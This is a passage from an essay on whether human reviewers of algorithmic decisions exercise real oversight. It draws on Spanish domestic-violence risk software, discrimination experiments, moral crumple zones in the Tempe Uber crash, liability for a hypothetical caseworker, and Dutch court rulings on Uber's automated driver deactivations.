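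The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) again puts acceptance at about 95 per cent. Either practice has barely changed in a decade or people are still repeating an old figure. The newspaper's investigation the year before had found that some women whom the software rated at low or no risk suffered further abuse, and that attackers murdered dozens of them. In those cases, the software's rating was too low and the officer's review did not correct it. But the murders alone do not show how often officers spotted a rating that was too low. There were more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, and about 85 per cent of the women were rated as facing little risk. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had released no comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness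 and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

Even full data would be hard to interpret, because a successful override can remove the evidence that it was needed. Suppose an officer raises a woman's risk rating, the police patrol her street, and her former husband stays away. The records would look the same as if she had never been in danger. An analyst who compared raised ratings with later attacks would count the overrides that prevented attacks as false alarms.

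Spain announced VioGén 2, a new version of its risk-rating software, in January 2025. The software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information about her. These changes are meant to improve the ratings, but neither tests whether officers notice when a rating is wrong.

### Reviewers who do intervene

*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) analysed the records of 40,539 people whom Ontario's correctional staff had assessed with a standard risk tool. Staff overrode the tool in 15.4 per cent of cases, about three times the reported rate in Spain or Catalonia. Of those overrides, 94.1 per cent (roughly 5,900) raised the person's risk level, and fewer than 400 lowered it.

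The tool may have underrated people far more often than it overrated them. Staff may also have found it safer to raise ratings than to lower them, since an official who lowers a rating can expect questions if the person reoffends, while one who raises it needlessly will probably never hear about it. The override rate fits both explanations. Testing them would require following people with similar scores to see whether those whom staff moved up reoffended more than those whose ratings staff left unchanged.

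A study of child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence that reviewers can recognise errors. The screeners decide which reports of neglect the county should investigate, with the help of the risk score described earlier. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) examined cases in which a technical fault had produced wrong scores. The screeners departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. The researchers could recalculate the scores, so they knew which ones were wrong without relying on the screeners' opinion. The screeners also had the caller's account of what had happened, which may have helped.

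In a study described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, screeners in Pennsylvania also reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced. The smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were more accurate, but it does show that the screeners changed outcomes.

Judges in Kentucky also changed outcomes, but in the opposite direction. The state had introduced a pretrial risk tool as a bail reform. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges disregarded the tool's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities in pretrial release grew, and total releases did not rise. In Virginia, judges who used a risk tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

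These judges all had real power over the outcome and used it, so their role was not symbolic. An overall override rate could not have revealed the problem in Kentucky, because it would have been the same if the judges had overridden as many recommendations without regard to race. Finding the problem required comparing defendants who were alike except for their race.

### An experiment on discrimination

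The European Commission's Joint Research Centre directly tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

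The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done two tasks a few months earlier. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which an imaginary project turned into 300, and decided how much to repay. The professionals' pay rose with the number of sums one of their chosen applicants had solved or the amount that applicant had repaid.

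The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the three conditions. One group of 460 professionals chose applicants without AI. Another 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality as inputs and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The remaining 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant.

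Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. The generic AI introduced a bias against women and led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, because German participants tended to favour Germans and Italian participants tended to favour Italians.

These overseers did not rubber-stamp the AI's advice. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed it in 55 per cent of cases, close to the half expected if they had ignored it and tossed a coin between two applicants. The EU Policy Lab, the Joint Research Centre's policy-design team, accordingly wrote in an early summary (2024) that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In a later article, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the team warned that human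 oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both statements can be true because the professionals departed from the advice far more often than Polish caseworkers or Spanish police did, but their departures did not cancel its bias. A slight bias in each choice can add up over thousands of loans.

The incentives may have contributed. The generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91 per cent against 85 per cent), so a participant who wanted to earn more had a reason to accept biased advice. A real lender can face the same temptation. Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops, where participants said they would generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

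Unlike most reviewers, participants in the experiment chose between two people rather than checking a decision that was about to take effect. They also risked only a few euros, and no rejected applicant could complain. But the experiment included a group of similar professionals who decided without the AI, which few organisations have. The researchers needed that group to separate the bias the software added from the bias people already had.

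A reviewer looking at one application at a time would struggle to catch discrimination against women, because any single choice of a man over a woman may have a sound reason and the discrimination appears only across many choices. Gaube and colleagues assign the task of catching it to what they call systemic oversight, in which someone monitors patterns over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned.

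### Records that would identify a symbolic role

If the loan reviewer in the invented year acts on every doubt, she approves 97.5 per cent of cases, close to the 97 per cent approval rate that Anthropic reports for permission prompts. She catches 55 of the 110 wrong refusals among her 11,000 cases and signs the rest. The lender knows only about the ones she caught.

To find the wrong refusals that the reviewer signed, the lender needs someone to decide a sample of the signed refusals again, with the full file but without seeing the software's answer or the reviewer's. The sample has to be large. A sample of 500 would contain two or three wrong refusals on average, but it could easily contain none or six by chance, so the lender's estimate of her catch rate could fall anywhere from 30 to 100 per cent. The lender can narrow that range by checking more files or using seeded cases.

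The lender also needs to know how good the reviewer's objections are. Only a fifth of them were right, but a low share can be acceptable when a missed error does much more harm than a needless objection. If leaving a woman in danger without protection is fifty times as bad as protecting one who is safe, a Spanish officer should raise a rating whenever there is more than about a 2 per cent chance that it is too low. That policy would be right even though most of the officer's overrides would be unnecessary. The lender should also break the objections down by reviewer and by type of applicant, since a total would not show a pattern like the Kentucky judges'.

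Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding standard, "synergy", in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone. To test for it, the lender would also have to give the reviewer some applications without the software's answer and see how well she decides them. If she alone would get 4 per cent of applications wrong, the software alone 1 per cent, and the two together 2 per cent, the lender would make fewer mistakes without her, even though she may catch some of the software's errors.

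Time per case is easier to collect, and an average as short as the one reported at Cigna can be enough to show that reviewers aren't reading the cases. A longer average is weaker evidence that they are, because a reviewer can leave a case open without working on it. The spread of times is more informative than the average. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on simple cases and twenty minutes on difficult ones is probably reading them, while one who spends almost exactly two minutes on every case may be working to a quota.

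The log should also record what happened after each objection, including whether the decision changed, who made the final choice and how long it took. At naviHealth, the company's doctors overruled some employees, and a log that counted only recommendations would have made those employees look influential. If the lender's head of operations restores the refusals in 50 of the 55 cases where the reviewer correctly objected, only five applicants benefit, and the reviewer's effective catch rate falls from 50 per cent to under 5. More training would not prevent that drop, because she had already found those errors.

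The record should also include what happens to the reviewer. If her objections fall from thirty a month to two after a manager complains about delays, while the software and the applicants stay the same, she has probably learned not to voice her doubts.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the outcomes of decisions people make with AI and give decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. A lender short of money might start by following up objections, which takes a few extra lines in the log, because rechecking hundreds of files takes skilled staff. But it would learn only about reviewers who object. After a month without objections, it would still have to recheck some of the signed files.

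## Who is blamed when a reviewed decision goes wrong

A log of approvals records the reviewer's name for each decision, and people look up that name when a decision turns out to be wrong.

At a hypothetical benefits agency, software checks claims against payroll records. Rosa applies for help with her rent. The software confuses her with another woman who has the same name and date of birth, counts that woman's wages as Rosa's, and proposes a refusal. Dana, a caseworker, has 200 proposed refusals to review that day, which gives her about two minutes for each. Her screen shows Rosa's supposed income but not the employer who paid it. She signs the refusal. Rosa falls behind with her rent and loses her flat, and five months pass before a tribunal discovers the mix-up.

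Rosa may sue for what she lost, and a court would then have to decide who is legally liable. A local newspaper and Dana's managers want to know who refused her, so somebody will probably be blamed publicly or disciplined at work. The agency's lawyers retrieve the log, which shows that a trained caseworker opened the case at 11.42 and approved the refusal two minutes later. The agency can present this to a court, an auditor or a minister as evidence of its diligence.

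An organisation can be liable for a decision, blame the reviewer for it and still use the log of the review as evidence of oversight. The agency could compensate Rosa, dismiss Dana and show the log to its auditor, all in the same month. The person in the loop is much more likely to absorb blame for the machine than liability, though critics of human oversight often describe it as liability.

### Why blame settles on the nearest person

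In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls someone in Dana's position a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the technology. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design. She also says operators tend to become "liability sponges", although her article is about how the press and the public assign blame and leaves theories of legal liability aside.

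The idea grew out of her work with Tim Hwang on the history of autopilot and cruise control, which the research institute Data & Society published in 2015 as *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* They found that as automated systems took over more of the flying, responsibility stayed with the pilot.

One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve then stuck open and coolant drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full throughout, so they thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.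 Within a fortnight, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that "human error" in such reports usually means the operator's error and leaves out the people who designed the control room or put off the repairs.

Official definitions can have the same effect. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet reached this aircraft. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time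 to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned. Dana is in much the same position if her agency's rules describe the software's output as a proposal. Since a proposal cannot itself refuse anyone, every wrongful refusal is then treated as a caseworker's mistake.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. When a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave another. Lawsuits followed against the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake". Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, apart from patients' reports of pain, and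 because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

On this reasoning, Dana is better off because the tribunal found the mix-up before the newspaper heard of it. The log counts against her because it shows she had the case open for two minutes, which looks like time in which she could have noticed something. Elish chose her cases to explain an idea, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed, but they suggest what makes blame more likely.

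### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, a review role that allowed perhaps a second or two for each decision.

The car's software failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. The car was a modified Volvo with its own automatic braking, but Uber's system disabled that braking whenever the system was driving. According to Elish, the Volvo would probably have stopped in time if its braking had been on. Video from inside the car showed the driver glancing down until just before the impact, and police later said she had been streaming a television show.

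Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, which described the software failures and the disabled braking, did not come out until just over two months after the crash.

Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she faced much of the publicity, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls the crash a stark example of a liability sponge and says the driver's role excused the automation's failures. But the settlement shows that the driver did not absorb all the liability.

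Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, treats the driver's streaming as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that rarely needs help, since passive monitors lose concentration and look for something else to do. That makes Uber's reliance on a safety driver look unwise, but it does not fully excuse a driver whose only task was to watch the road. Dana has a better defence, because she was doing her job at the pace her agency had set.

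### How people divide fault between human and machine

Experiments suggest that other people share the Tempe police chief's reaction. Researchers asked people eligible for jury service to assign fault in accidents where a machine had handed control to a human. Participants tended to assign more fault to the human than to the machine, its developers or the company responsible for it, even when probably nobody in the human's position could have met a reasonable standard of care. Handoffs in general did not explain the result.

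Participants answered in much the same way whether the researchers asked about blame, fault, cause or legal liability. Lawyers distinguish these carefully, but jurors are people like the participants, so jurors who blame someone can also end up finding that person liable. The mock jurors in the radiology experiments also changed their verdicts when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

Other studies have found that people are willing to blame an AI system itself. This may not help Dana much, because nobody can dismiss or imprison a program, and a public that wants someone punished may still blame the employee closest to the decision.

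Dana could also have faced blame if she had paid Rosa's claim instead. Even if the wages had turned out to be real, an auditor could have asked why she ignored the software. Htin describes social workers who use predictive tools for child welfare or housing benefits as facing blame either way. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the tool and something terrible happens, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

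The agency may even have made Dana worse at spotting errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on people who received AI assistance. Those whose systems gave direct answers without encouraging them to think the problem through relied on the systems more over time. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. If Dana's software has had this effect, a disciplinary hearing that examines only her failure to catch the mistake will overlook part of the cause.

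### Who has to pay Rosa

Dana is unlikely to be the one who compensates Rosa. Employers are usually liable for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*, a summary of an article on the legal site Lawfare, notes that this gives employers strong reasons to buy insurance and to defend their staff against claims. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers are more exposed, and often need their own malpractice insurance. Claimants also have a reason to pursue the organisation, because it has more money. Patients sued Cigna over PxDx, and families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict.

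Dana's signature could even make Rosa's case against the agency easier. If the software had refused the claim by itself, Rosa might have to show that the agency was careless in buying, testing or running it. Because Dana signed, Rosa can also argue that an employee was careless, and the law already has a rule making employers liable for that. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, some scholars propose extending this rule to AI agents, so that the people or companies they act for would be liable for what they do. The agency would then be liable for the software's mistakes as well as Dana's, and it would gain even less by having her sign.

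Data-protection duties do not pass to Dana either. The GDPR places them mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and the agency is still the controller when it employs a reviewer. Her involvement may help the agency argue that a decision was not solely automated, as discussed earlier under Article 22. That would change which duties apply, but the agency would still have to meet them.

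The law of negligence also points towards the agency, at least in principle. Htin analyses human oversight with the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use to decide whether someone took reasonable care. It finds a party negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that one proposed refusal in 50 is wrong, and that a wrongful refusal costs the claimant $2,000 on average. The expected loss is then $40 per refusal. If eight more minutes and a look at the payroll record would catch half of the errors, they would prevent an average of $20 of loss. The extra time costs the agency about $6 in wages, so it was negligent not to provide it.

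Ten more minutes on Rosa's case would have helped her and cost the agency $6. Dana, whose name is on the refusal, could not buy that time. She could have found it only by signing about four other refusals unread, so her burden includes whatever those claimants might lose.

A court might not reason this carefully. Htin warns that when nobody has defined reasonable oversight, courts tend to work backwards from the accident and conclude that someone must have failed to take a precaution. Public bodies also have special protections in many countries, and Rosa's tribunal may be able to restore her benefit but not compensate her for the flat. If so, she bears that loss, rather than the agency or Dana.

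### The vice-president responsible for going to jail

Criminal law can reach individuals whom a civil claim would pass over, and some companies appear to have planned for this long before AI became a concern. *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Braithwaite, 1984) drew on interviews with 131 executives in five countries. Two of the Americans described their post as "vice-president responsible for going to jail". If a court convicted the company and imposed a prison sentence, they would serve it.

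The joke, if it was one, describes a role whose holder is there partly to be punished. The arrangement might not have worked, because prosecutors can charge the company as well as the executive it puts forward. WilmerHale's *The Crime of Doing Nothing* recounts an American case in which food inspectors repeatedly found signs of rodents in a company's warehouses over three years. Prosecutors charged both the company and its chief executive, John Park. The company pleaded guilty, and Park went to trial.

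Park's case falls under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine. Sepinwall (2014), in *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility*, explains that the doctrine allows the government to punish executives who had a "responsible share" in an offence, even if they were not conscious of any wrongdoing. But the legal scholar Sam Buell, in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sam Buell on the Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, says that the prosecution has to prove a relationship of authority to the violation, and that people who show they were powerless to prevent it are not liable.

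The less authority a company gives the person in the role, the stronger that person's defence becomes, which makes them less useful as a scapegoat. A vice-president who could have stopped production is a plausible defendant, but one who could only sign forms might escape liability and leave the company to face the charge alone. It is less clear how the defence would apply to someone like Dana, who has the authority to reject a refusal but not the time to find out whether she should. She would be unlikely to need the defence, because the doctrine covers only minor offences, mostly under food and drug law.

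Less senior staff can still go to prison for mistakes that someone else made first. *Shadow of the law in cases of avoidable harm* (Donaldson, 2016) describes the case of Eric Cropp, a pharmacist in Ohio. A pharmacy technician mixed a chemotherapy drug with 23 per cent saline instead of 0.9 per cent, about 25 times the right concentration, and a child died. The pharmacy was rushed and short-staffed that day, and had computer problems. Cropp had not chosen these conditions, but he went to jail, a penalty that an employer cannot take on for an employee.

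Aviation law names the responsible person in advance. An American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this. The rule is decades old and has not changed as autopilots have taken over more of the flying.

Some newer laws put the fault on the organisation. Cronin's response to the Law Commission on corporate crime discusses British offences of failing to prevent bribery and tax evasion. These offences treat the company as directly at fault and as an actor distinct from its individual members. Under such a law, an agency could not escape liability by showing that Dana was the one who signed.

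Civil liability usually stays with the organisation, so the evidence only partly supports the claim that the human in the loop absorbs liability. Criminal liability and professional penalties can fall on a reviewer, especially if the reviewer holds a professional licence or someone has died. An office worker such as Dana is more likely to face discipline and public blame.

### What the organisation can show afterwards

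An agency that remains liable can still benefit from the records a reviewer produces. In the early 1980s, American companies that stored oil had to prepare a plan for preventing spills and have a professional engineer certify it. Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency looked at the plan only if a spill occurred. Until then, the engineer's signature was the only check. A careful engineer might have improved the plan a great deal, but the signature would not have shown whether the engineer had been careful.

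Similarly, nobody reads Dana's log while refusals attract no attention. After Rosa's story appears, the agency can use the log to show that a trained staff member reviewed her claim. Edelman argued that courts can come to accept such structures as signs of fair practice, so the log may help the agency even if the agency remains liable.

The same record can be used against the reviewer. At Park's trial, the government introduced the company bylaw that defined the chief executive's role, and Park admitted under cross-examination that sanitary storage was among his responsibilities. If Dana's job description says that she examines every refusal, the agency could use it against her in a similar way at a disciplinary hearing, even though it wrote that sentence to reassure outsiders and she had two minutes to examine each one.

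Braithwaite found that drug companies kept one kind of record to establish internally who was guilty and another to hide this from outsiders. "When companies want clearly defined accountability they can generally get it," he wrote. Rosa's agency might state publicly that "a review took place", while an internal report names Dana, her team leader and the date on which someone removed employers' names from the screen.

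A company's idea of who is responsible can also differ from the law's. In *Varieties of Responsibility and Organizational Crime*, Braithwaite and Fisse (1985) interviewed 30 head-office executives at six large Japanese corporations, along with civil servants. They distinguished four ways in which companies hold individuals responsible for organisational wrongdoing and examined how these can conflict with legal principles. A manager may therefore discipline Dana for something no court would hold against her, or fail to discipline someone a court would consider at fault.

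The agency also controls much of the investigation. *Laurent Cohen-Tanugi on Scapegoating in Corporate Crime Cases*, in Corporate Crime Reporter, describes what can happen when an employee under internal investigation asks for independent legal representation. The employer often provides one of its regular law firms, limits the budget and does not disclose the conflict of interest. The stakes in corporate crime are higher than in most benefit refusals, but the same imbalance could affect Dana. If the investigator asks whether she opened the payroll record, her answer will be damaging, whereas asking why the screen did not show the employer's name will lead the investigator to interview somebody else.

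Good records can hurt an organisation too. Suppose Dana had written to her manager in January to say that the screen should show employers' names, because she had already seen two claimants confused with other people. Her note would protect her, but it would also show that the agency knew of the problem before it refused Rosa. An agency concerned mainly with lawsuits therefore has a reason to prefer a bare log of names and times to a reviewer who records problems. The legal scholar Christopher Stone, quoted by Braithwaite, went further and said that keeping news of wrongdoing from the president can become somebody's job, perhaps the general counsel's.

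In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration required every laboratory that tested drugs to have a quality assurance unit that reported regularly to management, so that managers could not claim ignorance when they failed to act. The industry objected that the units would be less frank if officials, and through them consumer groups, could read the reports. The agency accepted this and agreed not to ask for the findings in routine inspections, though a court still could. A reviewer's record is most useful for fixing problems when it is candid, but a candid record is riskier for the organisation when outsiders can read it.

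### When nobody answers

Rosa's case may never reach a newspaper. When she writes to the agency, it replies that a caseworker made the decision. The caseworkers' office says it relied on the income figure in the system. The software company says its product only makes proposals, and that the agency chose how to match the records. All three replies are accurate, but Rosa still does not know who should have prevented the mistake.

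The writer Dan Davies calls an arrangement like this an "accountability sink". Blame gets lost between the people and procedures involved, whereas in a moral crumple zone it falls unfairly on the reviewer. The same review role can produce either result. People soon find someone to blame when there is a dead pedestrian and a video of the driver, but they may give up when there is only a standard letter with no name on it.

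Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that people make consequential choices at every stage of building an AI product, from selecting the data to testing the product, yet very few legal options exist when a company creates an unsafe one. If Rosa cannot recover anything from the software company and the agency has legal protection, adding Dana to the process will have given Rosa another person to write to without improving her chance of compensation.

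Making the reviewer more active might not make responsibility clearer either. Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining how a decision came about and attributing responsibility for it. If the software consulted Dana at several points, asking first whether two records belonged to the same woman and then whether the wages looked plausible, its path to the refusal would be easier to follow. But the result would depend on both her answers and its calculations, so it would be harder to say whose mistake it was. This is a drawback, though perhaps one Rosa would accept if Dana's first answer had prevented the mix-up.

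If Braithwaite was right that companies can establish accountability when they want to, an organisation that says nobody was responsible may not have looked. *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022) builds on the legal scholar Brent Fisse's principle that everyone responsible for a corporate crime should answer for it, including individual executives, departments, auditors and other firms. Mostly this would not mean punishment. The principle concerns crimes, and Rosa's refusal was probably not one, but it suggests a better response than blaming either Dana or nobody. The software company would have to explain why it treated a name and a date of birth as enough to identify someone. The agency would have to explain why it hid the employer's name and allowed two minutes, and Dana would have to explain what she looked at before she signed.

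Fisse also proposed judging an organisation by how it reacts once it discovers a wrong. By the time the tribunal rules, the agency knows that its software can confuse two people with the same name and date of birth. It could search its files for other claimants whom the software matched in the same way. If it dismisses Dana but keeps the matching rule, her replacement will have the same two minutes to read the same screen.

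## How courts and regulators tell real review from formal review

If Rosa sues the benefits agency, its lawyers will show the judge Dana's log. The judge can accept the entry for 11.42 as proof that a person reviewed the claim, or can ask what Dana could see and do in two minutes. Courts have taken both approaches. American judges in employment cases increasingly took employers' procedures at face value. In 2023, a Dutch court asked Uber for evidence that its reviewers had affected decisions, and Uber could not supply enough.

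### When judges accept the structure

When employees sued for discrimination, employers' lawyers pointed to the grievance procedures and other symbolic structures that companies had built in response to civil rights law. Most federal judges had helped run organisations or represented large ones before joining the bench, so these structures probably looked to them like ordinary good management. Judges began to treat the structures as signs that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman calls this *legal endogeneity*, in which courts take their idea of compliance from the structures that regulated organisations have built.

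*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) measured judges' deference to companies' internal structures in 1,024 federal employment decisions from 1965 to 1999, using every fiftieth case from a legal database. It distinguished three stages. In the first, a judge mentions a structure, for example by noting that a company has a grievance procedure. In the second, the judge treats the structure as relevant to whether the company discriminated. In the third, the judge infers from the structure's presence that the company did not discriminate, without examining whether the structure works. The paper counts only the third stage as deference.

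*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes a 1984 case in which an appeal court overturned a finding that a hospital had dismissed a man because of his race. The court accepted that the hospital had been cutting its workforce, though he was the only person to lose his job. It also counted against him that he had not used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The court gave the hospital credit for the procedure without asking whether it had ever changed an outcome.

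In a later case, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Under her employer's policy, she was supposed to complain first to that supervisor, and the policy included no promise of protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged both defects but still ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do".

Other judges looked more closely. When a power company refused a woman a promotion because her husband worked there, the court checked how the company had applied its rule against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there and had not mentioned it to her until she complained, and it ruled in her favour.

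Deference became more common over the period. In the district courts, where cases begin, it appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of decisions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeal courts, the researchers found none before 1980, but it appeared in almost 30 per cent of decisions by the mid-1990s. These figures probably understate deference, because the researchers did not count a judge as deferring if the judge made even a minimal attempt to assess the structure.

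Employers gained almost as much when a judge deferred to a structure without checking it as when the judge examined it and found it adequate. Krieger and colleagues estimated that each structure a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, after adjusting for the court, the type of claim, the judge's politics and other factors. On their estimates, an employee who would otherwise have had an even chance would have a 25 per cent chance if the judge deferred to one structure, and a 23 per cent chance if the judge examined it and found it adequate.

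Judges deferred to about as many structures as they examined, and found nearly half of the examined ones inadequate. They may have looked harder where something already seemed wrong, so the unexamined structures may have been inadequate less often. But they probably would not all have passed.

Some judges may have decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned the grievance procedure afterwards to support the result, and their written decisions would not reveal this. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because deference made a bigger difference among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. Deference also mattered when employers asked to win without a trial, even though judges must not draw inferences against the employee at that stage. The researchers suggest that a familiar structure makes an employer seem rational and fair, and that judges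 may not notice they are drawing an inference.

None of this research concerned AI. The structures it studied were mostly policies and procedures for a whole workforce, not a named person signing each decision, and the sample ends in 1999. The sample also omits disputes that ended before a judge ruled, including any that employees dropped because the employer's procedures looked too solid to challenge. The research therefore does not show whether a judge today would accept Dana's log. The California court in the Cigna case, at least, would not accept pushing a button as review if the patients' account was true.

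### The Uber ruling

Uber used software to look for signs of fraud among its drivers, such as repeated cancellations within a short time. A flag could lead to a temporary block on the driver's account. According to Uber, a specialised risk team then investigated, and two of its employees had to agree before the company closed an account permanently. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, explains that internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings. On paper, this was a stronger review role than Dana's or the loan reviewer's, because either employee could prevent a permanent closure.

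Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed argued that the decisions were solely automated and so breached Article 22 of the GDPR. The Amsterdam District Court rejected their claim in 2021. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court relied on Uber's explanation of its team's work in finding meaningful human involvement.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that result for three of the four. It held that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced these decisions or, as TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports, what qualifications or knowledge they had. WageIndicator's summary, *April 2023*, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver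 after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Uber's messages accused the three drivers of fraud without describing what they had allegedly done, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked for their side.

The fourth driver lost. Uber had told the driver which behaviour led to the decision, and nobody disputed that its staff had held an interview before closing the account. The court thought these facts made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

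An interview is reasonable evidence of real review, because a driver can supply facts that the software lacks, such as a reason for the cancellations. It is not conclusive, since an employee can conduct an interview after making up her mind, and staff might have examined the other three cases carefully without telephoning anyone. The court found that Uber had failed to prove its staff had done enough, not that they had done nothing. Without a record of the reasoning, a court may struggle to distinguish a conscientious reviewer from one who approves decisions without examining them.

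Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It also pointed out that the ruling concerned a few British drivers and events between 2018 and 2020. Both Dutch courts had heard about the same team, but the district court accepted a general description of its work, while the appeal court wanted to know what it had done in particular cases.

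The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give the three drivers information about the automated decisions, including the factors involved and their relative weight. Uber had argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court considered it disproportionate to withhold the information given the effect of unexplained dismissals, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer.

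In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. By then the company owed €584,000 in penalties (146 days at €4,000 a day), according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU. The union says Uber had only supplied more information about its human reviewers and repeated its argument that the decisions were not automated.

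The Court of Appeal held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision covers only solely automated decisions, so the fourth driver, whose case had received a genuine review, also lost the claim to an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision made by a person. He prefers the broader view of Austria's data-protection regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, an organisation that proves its human review is genuine can withhold the software's logic, even though the person affected may need it to show the reviewer what went wrong.

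In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations of drivers' accounts. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator that worked with the Dutch one, reports a finding of "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal and says its policies include human reviews.

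The fine shows that the timing of a review matters, though it does not help to distinguish real review from symbolic review. A driver whom the software blocks on Monday loses income from that day, even if an employee carefully reviews the case on Thursday. A review before permanent closure does not make the earlier block a human decision.

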